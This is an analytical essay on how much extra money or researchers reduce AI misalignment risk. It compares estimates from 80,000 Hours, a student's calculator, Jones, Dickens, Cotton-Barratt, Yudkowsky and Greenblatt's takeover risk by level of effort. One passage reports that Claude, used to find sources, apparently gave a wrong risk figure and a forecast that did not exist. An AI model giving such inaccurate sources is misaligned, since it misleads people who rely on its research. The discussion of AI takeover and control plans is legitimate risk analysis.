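The scores are logarithmic, with two points for each factor of ten, so users add them instead of multiplying. Solvability runs from 0, where doubling the resources would solve 0.01% of the problem, to 8, where it would solve all of it. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem gets the same score as certainly solving a tenth of it.

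This measure of marginal tractability counts only deliberate work on the problem as a resource. AI companies also reduce misalignment while trying to make their products work. The more of the useful work they do that way, the less doubling the deliberate effort should achieve.

In about 2017, Robert Wiblin's profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours scored the problem 4 out of 8 for solvability, meaning that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1% to 10%, and spending at about $10 million a year. By these estimates, another $10 million a year would have lowered the risk by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

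He also gave the problem 15 out of 16 for scale, which on the organisation's rubric means that solving it would cut the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points, and 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, which means that about 100 people work on it. One extra person would then reduce the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points (3 × 1% ÷ 100), or about 1 in 300,000. 80,000 Hours calls such conversions extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems. It treats a gap of three points or less between two problems' scores (up to a factor of about 30) as a close call.

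Wiblin's team had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise, but he doesn't explain how he derived the 1% and says that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The organisation later dropped the number. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) called the problem moderately tractable, and *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) announced a replacement for that article. The current profile, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, has no score. It calls the problem tractable and lists research and policy work that might help, but acknowledges that some people think progress is virtually impossible unless all AI development stops.

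The profile also argues that many more people should work on the problem even if the chance of success is low, because the stakes are so high. That may well be right, but "tractable" could mean that doubling the field removes 0.1% of the risk or 10% of it, and the difference adds up as the field grows. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working directly on the problem, and 80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand work on major AI risks. Five doublings would take 100 people to 3,200. Together they would have removed about 5% of the risk if each removed 1% of what remained, or about 30% if each removed 7%, and the record doesn't show which is closer.

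### A comment that became a default

The 7% figure comes from a career calculator that a student published in 2026, and it seems to go back to a comment from 2022.

That year, somebody considering a career in AI safety posted a table on the Effective Altruism Forum showing the expected value of such a career under different opinions about AI and the future. For scenarios where safety work plausibly mattered, the author gave the alignment field a 10% chance of averting a disaster that misalignment would otherwise cause. The author then divided this by the expected number of researchers to get the value of one researcher.

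A reader objected that this was an average, and that an extra researcher adds less than the average. If 500 people would have an 8% chance of averting disaster and 1,000 would have a 10% chance, the 1,000 contribute an average of 0.01 percentage points each, but the last 500 add only 0.004 each. The reader suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the field's cumulative work removes a fixed share of the risk, and said the results would be similar but a bit smaller if that share were 5–10%. The reader gave no evidence for that range and used it only to show how the method would affect the table.

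There is a reasonable argument for thinking in doublings of total work. Suppose alignment takes a fixed amount of work, but nobody knows how much to within a factor of 1,000. About ten doublings cover that range, and if the finishing point is equally likely to fall in any of them, each has a 10% chance of solving the problem. The argument doesn't establish how wide the range should be, or how much of it lies beyond what people could do in time.

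The table's author added a correction for diminishing returns and set its size by guessing what would happen if the field halved in size. A second reader thought nobody could work out how returns change as the field grows. The reader argued that a brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone but might have some chance with a whole organisation built around them, in which case returns would rise before they fell. 80,000 Hours accepts that this can happen within an organisation but expects diminishing, roughly logarithmic returns across a whole problem area.

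In April 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship published a calculator. It estimates how much a person would have to donate to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, to do as much good as an early-career safety researcher.

| Input | Default | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrongly |
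| Risk removed by doubling the field's cumulative work | 5%, or perhaps 7% | A forum comment suggesting 5–10% |
| The student's work before AGI | 1.7 of the field's 15,000 researcher-years | AGI in about 2033, and data on Norwegian academics' output |
| Share of that work nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | UN birth figures and a guess at other extinction risks |
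| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell |

The 90 billion figure is based on 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion expected future people. The student halved that, assuming an AI catastrophe has a 50% chance of being permanent, and added the people already alive.

The student's article gives 5% as the default effect of a doubling, but the student described it as 7% in a reply to a reader. The published results fit 7% better. Lowering the risk to 0.38% halves the answer to about $2.5 million a year, and also lowering the effect of a doubling to 3% brings it to $1 million. With a default of 7%, that second change would give about $1.1 million (three sevenths of $2.5 million), while a default of 5% would give $1.5 million (three fifths).

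With all the defaults, the career is worth $13.6 million in donations, or about 3,400 lives. The student would have to give an average of $5.1 million a year until AGI to match it. That figure allows for donations being worth less if AGI soon ends poverty or kills the people they saved. The $13.6 million looks somewhat high for these inputs. At 7% per doubling, 1.7 extra researcher-years in a total of 15,000 would be worth about $9 million. The spreadsheet may assign each researcher an average share of the field's effect, which the reader objected to in 2022.

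The student was less confident about the effect of a doubling than about any other input, and noted that nobody had measured it. Estimates can depend heavily on this kind of assumption, as when a LessWrong writer estimated the value of an hour's safety work. The cautious version gave the whole field a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%. The central version gave it a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%, which makes the field 250 times as effective. The estimated time needed to save one life fell from a year to five minutes because of this change and different assumptions about staff numbers, working years and lives at stake.

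### The correction

On 18 May 2026, the student added a correction after a member of Samotsvety found two errors. The group's 2022 estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 25%, not 0.75%, and the "January 2026" AGI forecast the student had cited did not exist. The group had published its last AGI forecast in January 2023, and the member considered it quite outdated. The student had used Anthropic's Claude to find sources and could not work out where the 0.75% had come from.

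The correct figure is 33 times as high. If nothing else changed, the value of the career would rise from $13.6 million to about $450 million. The student left the article unchanged, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply. One reader's separate estimate was close to the calculator's result with the corrected figures, but two estimates can agree because they rely on the same guess about tractability.

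The wrong risk figure affected the answer more than the choice between 3% and 10% per doubling, which changes it only about threefold. Somebody at Samotsvety could recognise the mistake because the group had published the right figure, but nobody can check the 7% that way.

Other readers questioned whether the number should be positive. One thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that a doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an average reduction of 8%. The reader replied that adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why earlier work did harm and a plan to avoid repeating it.

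### What funders have used

Open Philanthropy approached the question through its "last dollar", meaning the least valuable grant it expected to make before its money ran out. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, said in a 2021 interview that its very rough estimate for work on existential risk was about $200 trillion per world saved, or about $25,000 for each person now alive. At that price, a billion dollars would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.0005 percentage points, or one in 200,000. The estimate was a benchmark for a whole programme of grants, so it is weak evidence about alignment research in particular.

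The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used a figure twice as high in their 2021 case for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions. They assumed that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. They meant this to be cautious, and it was large enough for their argument because they multiplied it by an enormous number of future people.

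The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that also runs programmes to bring people into the field, chose to count "quality-adjusted research years" in its models instead of estimating risk. One such unit is a year of work on adversarial robustness (making AI hard to fool) by a research scientist of standard ability. The models give more or less weight to other kinds of researcher, levels of ability and topics. The organisation thought converting research into reduced risk would require strong assumptions, whereas it could at least check how many people a programme reached and what they went on to study.

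| Programme | Cost | Extra research years | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, for students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The estimate that a $5,200 party produced 150 years of research is hard to believe, and the Center for AI Safety warns against taking its numbers out of context. The ranking also depends on how the value of research changes over time. The Center's models discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, so six years of research done eight years from now are worth one year done today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later AI models will be better to study, would trade a year of research today for only 0.23 of a year then, and so would have much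 more reason to fund students.

Putting these research years into the student's calculator shows why the organisation was right to stop where it did. The party would have added 1% to the field's 15,000 researcher-years. If each doubling of that total removes 7% of the existing risk, the addition would remove about 0.1% of it, or 0.01 percentage points if the risk is 10%. This is ten times what Greaves and MacAskill expected from a billion dollars. The two projects define a researcher-year differently, but the difference is too small to explain a tenfold gap, so at least one of the figures must be badly wrong.

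### Charles Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much a society would spend to reduce that risk if it cared only about people already alive. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so an American should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones then had to decide how much the spending would reduce the risk.

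He began with a rough calculation in which spending 1% more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01% of its existing level, and called it "plausible" that the effect would be at least this large. If each further 1% increase had the same effect, doubling the spending would remove about 0.7% of the risk, a little less than Wiblin's 1%.

His main model uses a different formula, in which the risk δ falls as spending x rises:

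δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at a half. He chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, which he summarises in his slides as a fall in risk from 1% to 0.75%. He doesn't derive these values from past safety work, but he tests a wide range of them.

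At these settings, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different settings, the average optimum is 8.1%, and about two thirds of the runs give at least 1%. In a third of the runs, the optimum is zero, mostly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

These recommendations look too high on Jones's own figures. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. That spending would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones seems to mix units, measuring the value of a life in years of output but spending in ten-year blocks, which understates the cost tenfold. With consistent units, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend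 at his main settings would be zero.

Spending a lot could still be justified. The first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety if the risk were 5%, the median in AI Impacts' survey, or if the risk stayed at 1% but spending reduced it five times as effectively. Jones also leaves out the benefits to future generations and everyone outside the United States. But the answer depends more than his results suggest on how effective the spending is, which he had to assume.

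In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari praised Jones's paper for tackling an important problem despite a lack of data, but asked what the money would pay for. The costs of protection were well defined in the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop AI, so it is hard to price safety separately.

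### The figures in common units

Converting a share per doubling into points per billion dollars requires knowing the size of the risk and the amount already spent. For Wiblin's figure, the conversion in the table below adds a billion dollars over ten years to the $10 million a year he reported. For the student's calculator, it assumes an illustrative cost of $200,000 per researcher-year.

| Source | Share of risk removed per doubling | Percentage points removed per extra $1 billion | How they got it |
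|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, about 2017 | 1% | 0.03 to 0.3 | Staff judgement after interviews |
| Reader's reply, 2022 | 5–10% | – | Hypothetical |
| Student's calculator, 0.75% risk | 7% | 0.02 | Assumed, from a forum comment |
| Same, 25% risk | 7% | 0.7 | Same |
| Greaves and MacAskill | – | 0.001 | Assumed |
| Open Philanthropy, as told by Cotra | – | 0.0005 | Rough internal estimate |
| Jones, rough calculation | 0.7% | – | Assumed |
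| Jones, main model | – | 0.00001 | Assumed |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | Models research years, not risk |

Nobody measured any of these effects on risk. The closest to an elicited figure is Clatterbuck's survey range of 0.001 to 0.1 points per billion. Rethink Priorities' defaults for its large AI project give at most about 0.01.

The per-doubling figures differ by a factor of about 14, and the per-billion figures by a factor of more than 60,000. Part of the difference comes from the starting risk. The student's two rows use the same assumption about research and differ 33-fold only because one starts from a 25% risk and the other from 0.75%. The field's existing budget also matters. When Wiblin wrote, an extra $10 million a year would have doubled that budget, but now it would be a small increase for a field of several thousand people.

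Jones's main model gives a low figure because he spreads the effect over trillions of dollars. In his formula, the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the thousandth billion. With logarithmic returns, early money removes far more risk than later money, so a field that is still small can offer a much better return than in his model.

Even a range this wide may be narrow enough for some decisions. At $10 million per life, and counting only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, a billion dollars pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about 0.00003 percentage points. Every per-billion figure in the table exceeds that threshold except the one from Jones's main model. A government deciding whether to spend another billion could therefore ignore most of the disagreement, provided it trusts that at least one of the people guessing has the right order of magnitude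 and that the money will not make things worse. The estimates are much less useful to a graduate choosing between alignment and pandemic prevention, because a factor of ten in either direction could reverse the choice.

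## Chance of success and the value of extra work: Michael Dickens's cost model

Career advisers and funders mostly estimate the effect of extra work without estimating the chance that alignment succeeds. In March 2026, Michael Dickens published a small cost model that can be used to calculate both. Dickens, a former contractor on Rethink Priorities' model, wanted to know whether donors who care about animals should fund general alignment research or work on making an aligned superintelligence treat animals well. The animal-focused work is wasted if nobody solves alignment, so he needed a probability that somebody does.

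### Where the 12% comes from

Dickens assumes that solving alignment has a fixed but unknown cost. He puts it between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% probability that it is above about $32 billion, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. A companion model estimates how much people will invest in alignment. Alignment succeeds if the investment exceeds the cost, which happens in 12% of cases.

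An AI tool wrote the first version of the code, but Dickens chose every input himself. The 12% roughly matched his intuition, though he would probably have guessed a bit higher, perhaps 20%. He rightly didn't adjust the inputs to get the answer he expected, but the 12% is still no more reliable than his guesses about cost and spending. He had little reason to refine the guess about cost, because it cancels out of the comparison he cared about. That comparison depends on how much cheaper the work on animals is, which he put at 3 to 30 times.

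His other writing gives a check on the figure. Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, published the same month, divided the future into five cases (ASI is artificial superintelligence):

- 15% that current alignment techniques, or extensions of them, turn out to work
- 15% that advanced AI takes much longer than expected
- 15% that people decide not to build superintelligence
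- 15% that his whole way of thinking is wrong and nothing dramatic happens
- 40% that misaligned AI kills everyone

Dickens thinks people could solve alignment "the hard way" in the 30% of futures where they have more time. The chance of success would range from 15% if they never did to 45% if they always did. Both figures are above the model's 12%. The model's figure implies an 88% chance of failure, but he gives only a 40% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, partly because he thinks people may never build the dangerous system.

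### A higher chance and a less valuable dollar

A simplified version of the model needs no computer. It spreads the probability evenly on a log scale within each half of Dickens's range, and replaces his uncertain investment with a single total, *z*, the amount people will ever spend before the deadline. For totals between $1 billion and $32 billion, the chance of success is

P(*z*) = 0.25 × log₁₀(*z* / $1 billion) / 1.5

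The 1.5 is the width of the lower half in factors of ten. Above $32 billion, the chance starts at 25%, and each doubling adds three times as much as it does in the lower half, because the upper half contains three times the probability.

| Total spending | Chance of success | Points added by doubling the total | Points added by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 3% | 5 | 0.0048 |
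| $5.2 billion | 12% | 5 | 0.0014 |
| $100 billion | 50% | 15 | 0.0002 |

Between the last two rows, the chance of success quadruples and the value of an extra dollar falls about sixfold. Doubling the total is worth three times as much at $100 billion, but the total is 19 times as large, so an extra million dollars is a much smaller fraction of it.

The chance of success is all the probability that lies below the amount people will spend, while the value of an extra dollar depends only on how much probability lies just above that amount. An extra dollar can therefore become more valuable as spending rises. In this version, its value triples at the $32 billion boundary, where the probability gets denser, before it starts to fall again. A smoother curve would have no such jump, but the value could still rise over some range of spending.

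Dickens gave every dollar an equal share of the credit rather than calculating the value of an extra dollar this way. He had tried to model the chance that additional money would tip the problem from unsolved to solved, but found that it "made the math weird". Dividing 12% by $5.2 billion gives 0.0023 percentage points per million dollars, two thirds more than the 0.0014 that the next million would add. At $100 billion, the average is more than twice the marginal figure. This may matter little for his comparison, since he treated both kinds of work the same way, but a donor who took the average as the effect of a new donation would expect too much.

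### Problems of unknown difficulty

The general theory comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed it in 2014 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It covers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they don't know even to within a factor of ten, such as nuclear fusion or writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumed that people solve such a problem exactly when the total work on it passes some threshold.

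If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a log scale between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*, then

chance of success by the time people have spent *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

chance that one more unit of spending makes the difference = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*))

Every doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of success, a pattern economists of research call logarithmic returns. The second formula contains the amount spent and the width of the range, but not the chance of success.

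Both formulas give the value of extra work as estimated before any work has been done. If people have spent *z* without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, they can rule out every threshold below *z*, and the value of the next unit rises to 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)). In the simplified version of Dickens's model, the same correction raises the value of an extra million dollars by about 14% at $5.2 billion and doubles it at $100 billion. The value at $5.2 billion is then less than four times the value at $100 billion, instead of six times.

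By Cotton-Barratt's rough test, a problem belongs in this class if no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. Dickens's distribution fails because it puts about half of the probability between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He is claiming to know more about the cost than the theory assumes. To pass, an evenly spread distribution would have to span more than three factors of ten.

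The width of the cost estimate matters because a narrow guess can make extra work look decisive. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies Cotton-Barratt's model to all-or-nothing problems and gives AI alignment as a likely example. Suppose the world will spend $80 billion on alignment and somebody's best guess of the cost is $100 billion, the median in the simplified model. If that guess were certain, another $25 billion would turn sure failure into sure success. With Dickens's spread of possible costs, the same $25 billion raises the chance of success from about 45% to 51%. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that any one contribution is unlikely to settle the matter but may still be worth making.

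Uncertainty also matters when the best guess of the cost is far above planned spending, a case the essay stresses less. Suppose the best guess were $1 trillion and people were going to spend $5 billion. If the guess were exact, another billion would be worthless. With a wide range of possible costs, it has some value because the true cost could be far lower.

Logarithmic returns are a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem, and they can be badly wrong when something is known about it. Cotton-Barratt's exceptions include a task with a large predictable component, which sets a minimum cost, and a task with a slow but certain method, which sets a maximum. A reader of a later essay gave Covid-19 vaccines as an example. Nobody had spent anything on them when the disease appeared, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, because the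 money had to pay for doses for billions of people. Alignment could have such a minimum if, for instance, researchers can only test a method properly on very expensive models.

Alignment may also be less all-or-nothing than the model assumes. Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to fields containing many problems, where progress comes through steady partial gains rather than a single breakthrough. But *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that returns can be worse than logarithmic if some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others. If researchers pursued the best ones first, their progress would approach a limit, though over a long stretch of effort it would look much like logarithmic progress.

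### How much tractability can vary

In the simplified model, doubling the resources raises the chance of success by 5 to 15 percentage points. Thomas Kwa argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that for most problems worth analysing, the benefit of a doubling falls within a hundredfold range. His baseline was a problem that a doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and people rarely find an important problem that easy. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thought that humanity could do better than that on most things that are possible, including a colony on Mars.

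His argument does not apply to problems that are impossible, or to problems, such as teleportation, that nobody has a plan for solving. One reader suggested that alignment might be of the second kind, citing a remark by Bensinger that MIRI saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. Another estimated that 20 researchers working half-time for five years had already put 100,000 hours into alignment without agreeing on a solution, and took this as evidence that it was unusually hard. That is some evidence, but if returns are logarithmic, a problem still unsolved after 100,000 hours could have a fair chance of being solved in the next 100,000.

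The published figures for alignment differ by a factor of about 14 per doubling, which is well within Kwa's range. But that range applies to the effect of a doubling, not of an extra dollar. If two problems are equally tractable and one gets a thousand times as much money, an extra dollar does a thousand times as much on the problem with less money.

Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He wrote tractability as *p* / ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is total spending so far and *p* is the probability of success by the time it reaches *y*. Because of the logarithm, a large mistake about *y* changes the answer much less. For fusion, he guessed that the world spent $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there was a 50% chance of success by the time total spending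 reached 100 times its current level. An extra dollar would then be worth about $22. If reaching the same 50% chance took 10,000 times the current total, the dollar would still be worth about $11.

His fusion estimate includes the benefit of getting a reactor sooner, but solving alignment sooner adds little value unless the solution would otherwise have missed the deadline. A closer deadline leaves less time to spend money, which lowers total spending and the chance of success, but with logarithmic returns it makes each dollar more valuable. The best kind of work may also depend on the deadline. According to a project summary published by the Future of Life Institute, direct work on safety is better if human-level AI is near, while theory and building up the field are better if it is further away.

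### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky's account of extra work appears to contradict this one. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017), an investor named Amber asks a security expert named Coral to help a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods. The founder hasn't considered that people might trick the drones out of their money. Amber says that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies a project's odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against, a fivefold improvement makes them 200,000 to 1, which is still a 0.0005% chance. A project that started with a 15% chance would be worth trying to improve, and the same fivefold improvement would raise its chance to 47%.

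The odds of success are P / (1 − P), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Plotted against log-odds, the probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve that is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. For a small improvement,

change in P ≈ P × (1 − P) × change in ln(odds)

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on humanity's low chances used a doubling of the odds, or one bit, as its unit of progress.

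| Chance before | Chance after the odds double | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 12% | 21% | 9 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Christiano disagreed with most of that essay's factual claims but liked its unit, because people with very different views of the risk could use it to agree on how much a piece of research had achieved. He imagined a major theoretical advance that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. These changes differ tenfold in percentage points but are similar in log-odds, at 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits.

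However, log-odds are a poor unit for deciding what to fund. One reader compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a 50/50 gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance. The gamble is better, since it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but someone maximising average log-odds would turn it down. The reply was that log-odds are a sensible short-term target when the chance is very low and there will be more opportunities to multiply it, much as a gambler stakes only a fraction of her money on each bet. A donor still has to convert the result back into probability at some point.

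The curve makes a unit of progress most valuable near 50%, but in the simplified version of Dickens's model a dollar is worth six times as much at 12% as at 50%. Both can be true, because the curve doesn't show how much progress a dollar buys. By the formula above, a given gain in log-odds adds 2.4 times as much probability at 50% as at 12%. But in the simplified model, a dollar buys only a fifteenth as much log-odds at 50%, after $100 billion of spending, as at 12%, after $5.2 billion. A dollar therefore adds about a sixth as much probability at 50% (2.4 divided by 15). The curve would be a guide to the value of money only if each dollar bought the same gain in log-odds regardless of earlier spending.

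### "Likely to be solved, so worth funding"

In the worked example, an extra dollar is worth less where the chance of success is higher, so this inference does not hold in general. The mistake is to judge the effect of the next dollar by the result of all the money.

A higher chance of success goes with a better use of extra money when spending is the same and only the difficulty differs. Suppose two problems each get $10 million, and neither can be solved for less than $1 million. If the first costs at most $100 million to solve and the second at most $1 billion, Cotton-Barratt's formulas give them chances of 50% and 33%, and an extra dollar raises the first chance 1.5 times as much as the second.

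The inference also works for projects that have value only if alignment succeeds, such as the work on animals in Dickens's model. If the chance of solving alignment rose from 12% to 24% and nothing else changed, that work would be twice as valuable. The inference also works for a single project that would not happen without the donor. If a study would never start without a grant, and has an 80% chance of answering its question with one, the grant raises the study's chance of success from zero to 80%.

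### "Likely to be solved, so not worth funding"

Garriga-Alonso drew roughly this conclusion in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* and the discussion that followed, where he said that Anthropic's researchers should continue their work and everyone else should do something else.

Confidence alone is not enough to support that advice. Consider an optimist who thinks alignment will cost between $100 million and $10 billion, spread evenly on a log scale. If people will spend $5.2 billion, she should put the chance of success at 86%. By her estimate, an extra million dollars would add 0.0042 percentage points, three times as much as in the simplified version of Dickens's model, where the chance of success is 12%. The extra money adds more because she also gives more probability to costs just above what people will spend.

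Garriga-Alonso is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks the existing effort is probably enough. If he gives that a 90% chance, the value of extra work depends entirely on the other 10%. If solving alignment in those cases would cost between one and ten times the planned spending of $5.2 billion, an extra $1 million adds 0.0008 percentage points to the chance of success, more than half the figure at Dickens's 12%. If it would always cost more than a trillion dollars, or if alignment would fail because companies ignored a solution they already had, more research money adds nothing.

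The same can happen when the chance of success is 50%. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky thought it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI would be trivially easy, and also plausible that it would be fiendishly hard. If those were the only two possibilities and equally likely, the chance of success would be 50% and no donation could change it. Rethink Priorities' staff were thinking of something like this when they gave their AI projects such a low chance of having any effect. Cotton-Barratt's assumption of a smooth curve rules it out.

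The inference is also sound when success is so close to certain that little risk remains, or when other funders would replace whatever a donor withholds. Cotton-Barratt assumed that an extra contribution would not change how much other people spend, but thought that over the long term it might displace some of their spending. It might also attract more spending. Dickens guessed that a dollar spent on the neglected problem of animals would bring in up to ten dollars' worth of work, and assumed no such effect for alignment in general.

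### "Nearly hopeless, so useless"

In the simplified model, a field that will spend only $1.5 billion has a 3% chance of success, but an extra million dollars raises that chance by more than three times as much as it would for a field that will spend $5.2 billion. A low chance of success is therefore a reason to give when it is caused by a lack of money.

The inference is correct if total spending is $500 million. Dickens assumes that any solution costs at least $1 billion, so the chance of success is zero, and spending another $1 million leaves it at zero. The inference is also correct if alignment is impossible or if nobody has any idea how to start. Coral's case is similar, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

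But Coral's case assumes that nobody else improves the odds. Twenty independent doublings would turn odds of a million to one against into slightly better than even. Each early doubling looks worthless when it happens, but removing any one of them would lower the final chance from about 51% to about 34%. Someone who expects the other nineteen to occur should therefore value her own contribution at about 17 percentage points, while someone who expects to be alone should value it at almost nothing.

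It also assumes the pessimist is certain about the odds. Suppose he is 90% sure that they are a million to one against, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the probability of success is really 50%. His overall estimate is then 5%. Doubling the odds in each case would add 1.7 points, nearly all of it from the 50% case. Yudkowsky warned against relying too heavily on such reasoning, because people who plan around one hopeful assumption tend to add more. A plan that depends on four independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working.

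Pessimists more often conclude that something other than alignment research is a better use of their effort. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Dickens thinks campaigning for a pause in AI development is better than extra alignment research, and he held that view before he built the model. His 12% estimate is compatible with that view but doesn't establish it. In the simplified model, a pause long enough for total spending to grow from $5.2 billion to $100 billion would raise the chance of success from 12% to 50%, far more than any likely donation to research. The model doesn't estimate how much a campaign improves the chance of getting such a pause, which a donor would still need to know.

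## Ryan Greenblatt's estimates by level of effort

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, accounts for political will in his forecast. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates the risk of AI takeover separately for five levels of effort, which he calls Plans A to E.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years, heavy investment, and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities |
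| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | The two to nine months by which it leads its competitors |
| D | A small team inside a company that otherwise does little | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

He puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between.

The time available affects what researchers can try. Under Plan C, the company aims for a quick "handoff", in which AI systems take over the work of building and aligning later systems from people, even if the methods for making this safe are "janky". Under Plan D, the team gets what safety research it can out of the models and prepares for a handoff that is only plausibly safe. For Plan E, Greenblatt advises building political will to try to get out of Plan E.

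Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk is 68 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan E, a reduction of about 91%. Transformer quotes him as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and groups him with Stuart Russell, who thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation. Dalrymple's estimate of 5–8% for extinction assumed no further progress on alignment, whereas Greenblatt's estimate for takeover falls to 7% only with a decade of work and the cooperation of rival governments.

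Switching plans could reduce the risk by more or less than 68 points, because the circumstances that lead governments to adopt Plan A may also affect how hard alignment is. If a series of frightening failures persuades them, Plan A will tend to happen when alignment is hard, and the same effort would reduce the risk by more than 68 points in an average world. But if slow AI progress gives governments time to negotiate, it would also make alignment easier, so some of Plan A's safety would come from the slow progress rather than the agreement.

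### The overall estimate of 35%

Greenblatt told his colleague Buck Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that he put the unconditional chance of misaligned AI takeover at 35%. The podcast came out in 2026, but Shlegeris took five months to get the recording edited, so the estimate probably dates from around the time of the October 2025 post.

An overall estimate should be an average of the estimates for the separate plans, weighted by how likely each plan is:

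overall risk = sum over plans of P(plan) × P(takeover, given that plan)

Accepting all three figures limits how likely a person can think each plan is. If the overall risk is 35%, Plan E can be at most 41% likely, and only if Plan A happens in every other case. Plan A can be at most 59% likely. If someone gives Plan A a 5% chance, the average risk across the remaining plans must be about 36%, so Plan A's 7% risk barely affects the total.

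The plans describe what people do as very powerful AI arrives, while the 35% also includes the possibility that it never arrives. If there is a 10% chance that nobody builds it, the average risk across the plans rises to about 39%.

The overall risk of 35% would fall by 28 points, to 7%, if Plan A were certain, and rise by 40 points, to 75%, if Plan E were certain. Greenblatt therefore expects people to make a good deal of effort, and his 35% would be much too low if they didn't.

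His total for catastrophes of all kinds was about 50%, which includes the 35% and also covers people seizing power and then doing terrible things. He left out AI takeovers that turn out reasonably well, so catastrophes without an AI takeover must make up at least 15 of the 50 points. Better alignment could make some of these worse, because an obedient AI is more useful to a dictator.

Greenblatt doesn't expect the other half of futures to be close to ideal either. He guessed that if people stay in control, remain broadly sane and live in countries about as democratic as France, they will achieve only 10–20% of the possible value. This future might also count as an existential catastrophe, though Greenblatt doesn't include it in his 50%.

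Greenblatt used a deliberately extreme example to show why this matters. If the risk of takeover is 5% and a future without takeover is worth 10% of its potential, the expected value is 9.5%. If the risk were 80% but a future without takeover were worth 50%, the expected value would be 10%, slightly better. He thought this would be an awful trade to make in practice. But a donor choosing between small projects could reasonably fund one that improves the futures where people keep control instead of one that makes takeover a little less likely.

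### Why he would work on Plans C and D

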